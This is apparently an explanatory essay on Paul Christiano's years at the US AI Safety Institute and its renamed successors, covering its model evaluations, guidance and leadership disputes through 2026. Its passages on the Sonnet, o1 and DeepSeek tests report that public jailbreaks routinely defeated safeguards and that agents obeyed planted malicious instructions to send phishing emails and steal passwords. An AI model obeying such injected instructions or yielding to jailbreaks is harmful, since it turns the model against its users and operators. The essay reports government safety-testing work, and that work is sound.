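According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, Cruz argued in another letter that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, should register as a foreign agent. One of his reasons was that the group seemed to have helped shape the institute's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models. He noted that the draft cited the group's work several times and that the group belonged to the institute's consortium. NIST normally consults outside experts and cites their research, so neither fact is evidence of anything improper.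 But both show that the institute was drawing on a research community that critics already thought had too much influence. NIST could have answered that criticism by showing which other groups it had consulted.

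## What Christiano did in office, 2024 to early 2026

The draft guidance that Cruz complained about was one of the first things the institute published after Christiano arrived. The institute later tested two American models before their release and, under a new president and a new name, tested Chinese models and gave advice on statistics. The OpenAI Foundation, whose board Christiano joined in September 2026, credits him with work on evaluating frontier models, "including capabilities with national security implications", and on ways to reduce the risks. This matches the job Raimondo gave him, but no published source shows which tests he designed or which guidance he wrote. Because the institute mostly published under its own name, readers can judge from its record whether it ignored its instructions or exaggerated the dangers, but not how much of the credit or blame belongs to him.

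### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

The institute had no power to make companies hand over their models. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST also promised joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and feedback to the companies on making their models safer. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding. Either company could presumably have stopped cooperating if it disliked the results.

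Working with Anthropic raised a possible conflict of interest for Christiano, who had been one of its trustees until April 2024. For a year after that, he probably needed the Commerce Department's approval to work on matters involving the company. The first model the institute tested under the agreements, in October 2024, was Anthropic's. Neither NIST nor the department has published anything showing whether he worked on that test, recused himself or received permission.

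### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Before Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, the American and British institutes tested it and shared their first findings with the company. They published the results in a technical report on 19 November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the safeguards meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared the new Sonnet with the old one and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Those three models were already public, so the comparison helped show what the new model would add to the tools criminals already had.

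For most of the tests, the model worked as an agent. It proposed a command, the testers' software ran it on an isolated virtual computer, and the model received the result and proposed the next command. The staff first tried this on a practice set of tasks and checked the results for signs of bugs or badly worded prompts that were holding the model back. They fixed the problems they found before running the full set.

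In December the institutes published a similar report on OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI (2024)). The early version of o1 they received made many mistakes in calling tools and formatting its answers, so they adjusted their software and ran all the tests again. They didn't report on the model's safeguards, and their version lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. This time the American institute sensibly got help from other agencies, which had most of the expertise on weapons. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the hacking attempts, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

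The table gives the main scores in percent. "Best other" is the highest score among the comparison models, which in December included the upgraded Sonnet. A cyber task counts as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts.

| Test | Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking puzzles | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| UK: hacking tasks, technical non-expert level | 90 | 82 | 79 | 90 |
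| UK: hacking tasks, apprentice level | 36 | 29 | 36 or 46 | 46 |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| UK: software engineering | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| UK: general reasoning | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

Some of these differences amount to a single task. In the British test, Sonnet solved five of the 14 apprentice-level tasks (36 percent) and the best comparison model solved four (29 percent). On the American puzzles, Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. US AISI and UK AISI warned in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary for general readers, that small differences might fall within the margin of error, but the summary does not give the margins.

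The o1 result on the American puzzles looks more substantial. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved every puzzle that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. It was ahead of the best single competitor on four puzzles and behind on none. If two equally good models differed on four puzzles, the same model would be ahead on all four about one time in eight. The institutes concluded that o1 was largely on par with the others apart from some added ability in cryptography, which is about as much as the results support.

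The table has two entries for o1 because that summary gives 36 percent and the technical report gives 46. NIST revised the summary in February 2025 but did not remove the discrepancy. There were so few tasks that ten points is only one or two of them, but o1 would be behind the best comparison model at 36 percent and level with it at 46.

The scores on the test of improving machine-learning models are also odd. Sonnet scored 57 percent in November, but a month later the best of the comparison models scored 49 percent. Unless the testers left Sonnet out of that comparison, its score had dropped by at least eight points, presumably because the setup or the choice of tasks had changed.

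The American institute tested Sonnet's knowledge of biology with 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, on subjects such as DNA sequences, cloning and how to fix a failed experiment. Sonnet did clearly worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. It was about equal to them on reading tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it could use software designed for that task. The institute didn't ask about biological weapons, and it acknowledged that watching people do real laboratory work with and without AI would be a better guide to the danger. Britain withheld its biology findings.

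The most worrying results were about safeguards. In most cases, the American testers got Sonnet to answer requests it should have refused by using publicly available jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. The British testers also routinely got around the safeguards. Both noted that other companies' models had the same weakness. The institutes published these results even though they were embarrassing for Anthropic, which counts against the idea that Christiano's old connections had made the American institute lenient.

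The tests also don't support the suspicion that the testers wanted to alarm the public, since they could have made the results sound much more alarming. Their method did favor finding danger in one respect. They had tuned their software for Anthropic's models, so they were more likely to notice any jump in Sonnet's abilities. They disclosed this and explained that it made the comparison with OpenAI's models less fair.

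The institutes also warned that their results didn't show whether either model was "safe or appropriate for release". Their testing time had been limited, and real users would find better techniques. They had spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a determined attacker with more money might get further. Nobody had set a score at which the institute would advise a company to delay a release.

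The handling of uncertainty was respectable but incomplete by NIST's standards. The charts show error bars of one standard error, which should cover the true value about two-thirds of the time, whereas NIST certifies its vitamin D sample with 95 percent probability. In the December report, the institutes wrote that the bars didn't reflect how much the results might have changed with different agent designs. If the drop in Sonnet's score was real, the error from agent design may have been as large as many of the differences they reported.

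A less noticed exercise that autumn was closer to NIST's traditional work, and similar to what metrologists do when they send one sample to several laboratories. In October and November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and met every week to compare results. The aim was to learn how several institutes could test a model together, and NIST acknowledged that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model itself.

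### Guidance on misuse

In July 2024 the institute released draft guidance for developers, US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which NIST calls AI 800-1. A longer second draft, US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed on 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The second draft is voluntary and sets out seven objectives for developers: identifying how someone might misuse a model, planning for it, protecting the model from theft, measuring the risk, reducing it before release, watching for misuse afterwards, and disclosing what they have done.

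The institute acknowledged that this is hard and listed seven difficulties, including the gap between cheap tests and realistic ones. Another is that a model is only one part of committing a crime. Someone who wants to make a weapon also needs materials and equipment, and controls on those may matter much more than the information a chatbot provides.

The institute consulted outsiders much as NIST had done for its risk framework. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft of its misuse-risk guidelines, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) complained that nobody could yet measure some of these risks properly and wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance. It also objected that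 the draft treated all large models alike. In ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked for a way to report misuse after release and for attention to systems in which several AI agents interact.

In a footnote to the second draft, the institute conceded that developers may be unable to meet some objectives fully because the science isn't ready, which is close to what the software companies wanted. The institute also added material on models that anyone can download, on the roles of cloud companies and app stores, and on how to measure misuse. New appendices cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The draft also puts more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

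The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI models, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stricter safety rules, wrote in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) that it was pleased to see some of its suggestions in the new draft. These groups wanted different things, so it is hard to argue that the institute listened only to effective altruists. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, but NIST's list of the institute's publications up to December 2026 does not include a final version.

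The subjects of the guidance and the tests are the best evidence on whether Christiano brought a personal agenda. Footnotes in the second draft tie it to a section of Biden's executive order that asked for guidelines on testing powerful models and managing their risks. The draft covers only deliberate misuse and expressly excludes accidents. Its examples are weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and fake sexual images of real people, and the last two are already common. The danger Christiano is best known for, AI that takes over without anyone asking it to, barely appears, even though the order listed evading human control among its examples of serious risk. If he was trying to turn NIST's attention to AI takeover, he had little success in its public documents.

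Biden's order gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of what to test, and the institute added software and AI development. Critics have a slightly stronger case here, because people who worry about AI takeover are particularly interested in whether AI can improve other AI. The institute gave a more ordinary reason, that a model might help someone make other software more capable. The addition was within the instructions, since the order had only given examples, and the British institute tested the same thing. Critics who wanted more work on discrimination could still complain, because neither the tests nor the misuse guidance dealt with it. The guidance referred readers to NIST's older risk framework for that.

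### A new president and a new name

Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after taking office in January 2025, but this didn't abolish the institute. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year, and Elizabeth Kelly announced in early February that she was leaving the institute. The government sent no institute staff to that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

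On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees (Meyer 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). The targets were people on probation, usually those in their first year of a government job. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Christiano had been there for ten months, so he probably was too, if his post had the usual terms. Axios couldn't tell whether the administration objected to the institute's work or was simply dismissing whoever was easiest to dismiss. The planned dismissals threatened NIST's staffing much more than VentureBeat's report a year earlier that scientists might leave over Christiano's appointment.

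At his confirmation hearing, the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had called NIST's scientists some of the greatest in the world. In June 2025 he re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had already planned a bill that also dropped "safety" from the name, renaming the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

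The center is supposed to be the AI industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, it also has to compare American models with those of "adversary" countries, track how widely people use foreign AI, and look for security flaws and foreign influence. The work with American companies continued. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both governments' testers looked for weaknesses in several versions of its system for blocking jailbreaks before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic says their findings helped strengthen the system. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that the agreements of August 2024 survived the change of government.

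Christiano also stayed, but his title changed. His NIST staff page, last updated on 29 April 2024, still lists him as head of AI safety. In a biography on the website of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, he describes himself as a technical advisor at the center. He must have written this after the center got its name in June 2025, and it was online by June 2026. His title therefore changed between April 2024 and June 2026, quite possibly when the institute became the center. By September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was calling him a senior tech advisor, which may have been a promotion or a fuller version of the same title.

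Nobody has explained the change. "Advisor" sounds less powerful than "head", but the agency had just removed "safety" from its name and might have changed his title regardless of its opinion of him. By September 2026, he had worked there for about two years and five months, compared with about a year for Kelly. He had served under both a Democratic and a Republican president, and either administration could have removed him if it thought he was an ideologue.

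### Tests of Chinese models

The center's most visible work under Trump was very different from the tests of 2024. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, against four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The center used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

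- On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best.
- When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model went along with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.
- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an outsider. In a simulation, they sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
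- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party.

The security findings are useful to any company considering building on DeepSeek, but other findings are more open to doubt. The center's claim that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones rests on a single American model, which was 35 percent cheaper on average. The center looked for Chinese propaganda because Trump's plan directed it to look for foreign influence, and its published findings don't include a similar check for American propaganda. Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". Less than a year earlier, the institute had cautioned that its comparisons could not reliably rank different companies' models and were not an endorsement of any of them.

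Critics had feared in 2024 that ideology would shape the institute's choice of tests. The DeepSeek report is a better example of this than anything the institute published under Biden, though the ideology had nothing to do with effective altruism. The report's answers may well be accurate, but an elected government chose questions whose answers were likely to please it, and a cabinet secretary then used those answers to promote American products. No source shows what part Christiano played in the report.

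The center's scientists did publish less convenient results. In December 2025 CAISI released a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model scored 40.0 percent on one set of hacking puzzles, far below the 73.5 percent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, but 93.1 percent on one mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English. The table of scores has no margins of error, so readers can't tell whether a lead as small as the one in mathematics is due to chance.

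The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, was much better in this respect. To combine scores from many benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method that psychologists use for school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability $\theta_i$ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty $\delta_j$. The probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

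A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability, and a better chance of solving an easier one. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. The center then put the abilities on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

DeepSeek V4 scored 800, give or take 28 with 95 percent confidence. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. These ratings imply that on a task DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. The much smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, give or take 46. Its range overlaps with DeepSeek's, so the two may be equally capable.

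The center concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. Several precautions make the center's estimate more believable. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, included tests that DeepSeek couldn't have trained on because they weren't public, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs, which it probably would have left out if it only wanted to advertise American AI.

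After a halt to publication in June 2026, the center released two more assessments in July. In one, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but might resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other downloadable Chinese models. The other was a joint assessment with Britain, so that partnership had survived as well. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's newest model completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

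The whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models completed it in six and seven of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so real companies should be harder to attack. Still, the models had improved quickly. In late 2024, the best models could solve fewer than half of the tasks that the British institute considered suitable for an apprentice. Less than two years later, testers could observe one of the "hypothetical risks" that Divyansh Kaushik thought NIST's scientists might worry about, so the institute's decision to start on cyberattacks early looks right.

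### Guidance on benchmarks and statistics

The center's 2026 guidance dealt with weaknesses visible in its own earlier tests. On 30 January it released a draft, AI 800-2, on how to run automated benchmarks. The draft covers choosing what to measure, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST wrote that the advice drew on the center's experience testing frontier models with American companies, and allowed 60 days for comments.

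A wide range of people replied to the draft guidance. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and easier to reproduce, and asked NIST to expand it. Princeton University researchers submitted findings on the reliability of AI agents in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The center also discussed testing practices with foreign governments and companies in San Diego in December 2025. It didn't plan to publish the comments it received, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whose advice it took.

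In February 2026 NIST published AI 800-3, a report on statistics by staff from the center and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. They analyzed the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and assessed the simple formula for standard errors, essentially the one the institutes had used in 2024. They concluded that the formula gives valid margins of error for a model's accuracy on a wider pool of similar questions, but needlessly wide ones for its accuracy on the test's own questions.

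The statisticians preferred a method that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability, much as the center did for DeepSeek V4. This method can reveal differences that an average hides and that would matter to someone deciding whether to rely on a model. For example, a group of models averaged about 83 percent on two sets of reasoning problems. On the first set, which was about reading tables, a model that got a question right once would usually get it right again. The models were less consistent across repeated attempts at the same question on the second set, which was about spotting logical fallacies.

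Christiano is not among the six authors NIST lists for AI 800-3 or the eight it lists for AI 800-4, a March 2026 publication on monitoring AI systems after release. He may have advised on either, but the named authors deserve the credit. By 2026 the center was publishing work that combined frontier model testing with NIST's measurement science.

The center, which was renamed again in autumn 2026, has since turned to the question it couldn't answer with its biology test in 2024. Its latest draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is about measuring how much AI improves what people can do. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

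## The hiring and removal of Collin Burns in April 2026, and what followed

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to direct the center, but he was removed within days. Anonymous sources attributed the removal to the White House, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. In Christiano's case in 2024, anonymous sources had said the objections came from NIST's own staff. Over the next seven months the center lost another director, stopped publishing evaluations for several weeks, changed its name and, according to two former officials, began reporting informally to the White House.

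### Two accounts of the removal

The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, was the first to report the story, on 23 April. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Commerce had picked Burns but, while he was still being onboarded, picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but gave no reason.

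The Washington Post published a different account the next day. Its reporter, Ian Duncan, cited sources who said the White House had pushed Burns out after four days on the job. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone four days into a government job is usually still in onboarding, so both descriptions of Burns's status could be true. The Commerce official's phrase "move in a different direction" doesn't rule out White House involvement, since the president's staff could have told the department to do so. Mitchell quotes nobody at Commerce denying that. She corrected her article, which originally said that Burns would leave the center, and the correction fits the department's suggestion that he had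 never fully joined.

The Post's explanation is more convincing, even though its sources were anonymous. Departments rarely choose a director and drop him the same week, so something probably changed in those few days, and Commerce has offered no other explanation. But Burns's background is unlikely to have surprised everyone. His LinkedIn profile showed that he had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, and Commerce can hardly have missed it. More likely, the department knew and the White House found out late.

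By then the administration had been quarreling with Anthropic for months. In the fall of 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "fearmongering", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic later told the Pentagon it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security", and the two sides went to court.

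The administration also needed Anthropic. The company's new model, Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that only about 40 organizations could use it, reportedly including the National Security Agency (NSA). On 17 April Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, reported that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, planned to talk to Anthropic's chief executive about Mythos. If the Post's sources are right, the White House was planning this meeting at almost the same time as it forced Burns out for having worked at Anthropic.

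The one-year ethics rule that applied to Christiano would also have applied to Burns, which was a respectable reason to hesitate over him. The center tests Anthropic's models, and a director who had to stay out of discussions about Mythos would have missed some of its most urgent work. But Commerce presumably knew this when it chose Burns, and it didn't give this reason when it dropped him. It also didn't criticize his research or competence.

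### Chris Fall and the order to stop publishing

Fall had spent most of his career in government science. He ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office, and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technology research. He had run much larger scientific organizations than the center, but his published career history includes no job at a company that builds frontier models.

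The center's testing expanded at first. On 5 May NIST announced new agreements with AI developers and said that companies often give the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Fall said that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the same month, Commerce removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

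On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave much of the responsibility for testing to other parts of the government. It required the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They would also decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release.

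A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's report, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center could continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought Trump's order had assigned a new group to do what the center was already doing.

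Some results probably should be secret, because a detailed account of what a model can break into might help an attacker. But the center's public reports mostly contained scores and descriptions of methods. If that kind of information is classified, other laboratories can't repeat the test or find the mistakes in it, a problem any NIST chemist would recognize.

In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of concerns about their hacking abilities, and the company took them down. Commerce lifted the controls after about two weeks. Mitchell reported in July that, according to Anthropic, researchers from the center had tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may be accurate, but NIST's list of the center's publications includes no report on those tests, so the public had only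 Anthropic's description of what the testers thought. In 2024, by contrast, anyone could read that government testers had got past the safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases.

Fall held technical meetings in Washington during the dispute, but more senior officials were competing for control. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross hadn't acted urgently enough. That month, *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that is often critical of Trump, argued that the administration's cuts to agencies and contradictory views on regulation made it hard to trust with overseeing AI. The Anthropic case alone supports the criticism of contradictory views. In under four months,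 the administration had consulted the company, reportedly removed an official over his connection to it, restricted its models and then lifted the restrictions.

### What the center could still publish

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". An earlier version of his office's press release described a letter from "a coalition of bipartisan Senators", but Budd was the only signer (Budd, 2026), and the office later edited the release. Budd accepted that the NSA should have a large role in testing. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

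The center resumed publishing three weeks later, with a report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July. Its joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. NIST lists a later report on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. No source shows whether Budd's letter made a difference, whether officials lifted the pause, or whether the pause had ever applied to Chinese models.

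The July reports are useful evidence on whether anyone was softening the center's conclusions. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Both gaps were smaller than the eight months it had estimated for DeepSeek V4 in May. These findings would have been unwelcome to an administration that wanted to hear that American AI was far ahead.

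The report on Kimi K3 was more reassuring for Washington. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The American models were tested with their safeguards turned off, which makes sense for measuring ability but means that ordinary users couldn't easily get the same results.

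American models appear in these reports only for comparison. NIST's list contains no full evaluation of an American model since the o1 report of December 2024, so the center had largely stopped publishing such reports long before the June order to pause. The order may have partly confirmed an existing practice.

In August Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, made a narrower complaint in a letter to Lutnick, writing that the center no longer published findings on how Chinese models manipulate their answers (Khanna, 2026). House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) connects this to the center's lack of a permanent leader. Khanna was right about the omission. The center's 2025 report on DeepSeek covered censorship, while the stated scope of the full report on GLM-5.2 includes only capabilities, security and safeguards.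 But political pressure from Trump's side seems an unlikely cause, because checking for Chinese propaganda was part of his own AI Action Plan. The staff may have had less time or given priority to hacking.

### Fall's resignation and the White House's new role

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department had not publicly described it that way in April, when its spokesman announced Fall as the center's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Nobody has publicly given another reason for his resignation, and no source shows that anyone forced him out.

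Arvind Raman took over as acting director. A former dean of engineering at Purdue University, he had become NIST's director three weeks earlier; NIST (2026) announced his confirmation on 6 July. Commerce expected to name a permanent director for the center within weeks, but it still hadn't by early November. In one respect the arrangement brought the center closer to NIST's scientists, because the same person now ran both the center and NIST's laboratories.

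In the fall the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" here covers all AI, not only machines more intelligent than people. NIST made the same change to its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), which it last edited on 30 September 2026.

The center's tasks stayed much the same. They include leading unclassified evaluations of risks to national security and, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This focus might reassure someone who worried in 2024 about tests for hypothetical dangers. The center also has openly political tasks. It is supposed to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure "U.S. dominance"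 of international standards. These tasks may make it harder to persuade foreign laboratories that the center's tests are neutral, although a standards agency can promote its country's industry and still measure accurately, as NIST has done since 1901.

In October, the technology news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes the report, which doesn't name the three. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce and said the center's leaders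 needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. Commerce had chosen a director whom the White House would not accept, which could well have been one of those problems, though the official gave no examples.

If these reports are right, Cairncross was already helping to manage the center when he told it in June to stop publishing. His order then looks more like an instruction from a manager than outside interference. The White House would also have been involved in running the center months before the public heard about it.

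On 8 November, the Associated Press cited two anonymous former government officials who said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The AP also wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research, which was too sweeping, since the center had published at least three reports on Chinese models after the June order.

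Critics of the arrangement told the AP they feared politics would influence decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also worried that officials might alter or play down the center's findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, the group where Divyansh Kaushik worked in 2024, wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The AP also reported that some people hoped being closer to Trump would bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

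They have a point about the money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and no more than the sum Senator Schumer announced in March 2024. A small office that no senior official cares about can easily lose its staff, its budget and its access to models. Still, White House attention had brought no reported increase in funding by November, though Congress sets the budget and six months was a short time in which to expect one.

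Part of the critics' fear has more evidence behind it. Officials controlled when the center could publish and, according to the Post, who could lead it. No published evidence shows that anyone changed a result. Informal reporting lines make such changes harder to detect, because outsiders can't request the records of a chain of command that doesn't officially exist.

### 2024 and 2026 compared

| | Christiano, 2024 | Burns, 2026 |
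|---|---|---|
| Job | Head of AI safety, below the director | Director |
| Who reportedly objected | An unknown number of NIST staff | The White House |
| Tie at issue | Effective altruism and longtermism | Recent employment at Anthropic |
| Channel | Threats to resign, reported by VentureBeat from anonymous sources | A request that he resign, reported by The Washington Post from anonymous sources |
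| Commerce's position | Announced him a month later and didn't comment on the threats | Said it had moved in a different direction |
| Result | Took the job and was still at the center in September 2026 | Out after four days |
| Complaints in Congress that followed | Cruz suspected the institute's staff of being too close to AI companies | Budd and Khanna wanted the center to publish more |
| The center's work afterwards | Joint tests of two American models, published in detail | Tests continued; a pause in publication, then reports on Chinese models |

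The outcomes differed mostly because the White House could overrule the Commerce Secretary and NIST's scientists could not. The scientists could only complain, leave or talk to a reporter. This difference in power also makes the Burns case easier to check. Commerce confirmed within days that it had replaced him, but there is no public record of the resignations that VentureBeat's sources threatened. It remains uncertain why Burns was replaced and how many people objected to Christiano's appointment.

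The reported objections also differed in kind. VentureBeat's sources worried about a set of beliefs and how they might affect the institute's objectivity, a concern that is hard to prove or disprove and that no ethics form covers. Burns's connection to Anthropic was listed on his LinkedIn profile, and on paper it was easier to deal with because the government had a standard remedy, recusal. But recusal is meant to stop an official from favoring a former employer, and it would not have resolved the White House's objection, which seems to have been to Anthropic itself.

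The pause in publication came from a broader struggle over who should test AI models, so it would be going too far to blame the events of the summer on Burns's removal. Burns would probably have received the same order as Fall. The center had to pause even though the administration itself had chosen Fall as director, and he was gone by the end of July.

The White House did not remove everyone with a past connection to Anthropic. Christiano had helped oversee the company as a trustee until April 2024, and he was still working at the center five months after Burns left. He may have been kept because his connection had ended two years earlier, or because his job was less visible than Burns's.

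## The OpenAI board seat and the recusal of September 2026

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano, who had previously worked at the company, was joining its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee. He would also be a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. Axios reported that he was joining both boards, but he became a director only of the nonprofit. The Foundation still described him as a "Senior Tech Advisor" at the center, so he was helping to oversee OpenAI while advising a government body that tests its models.

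### What the committee can decide

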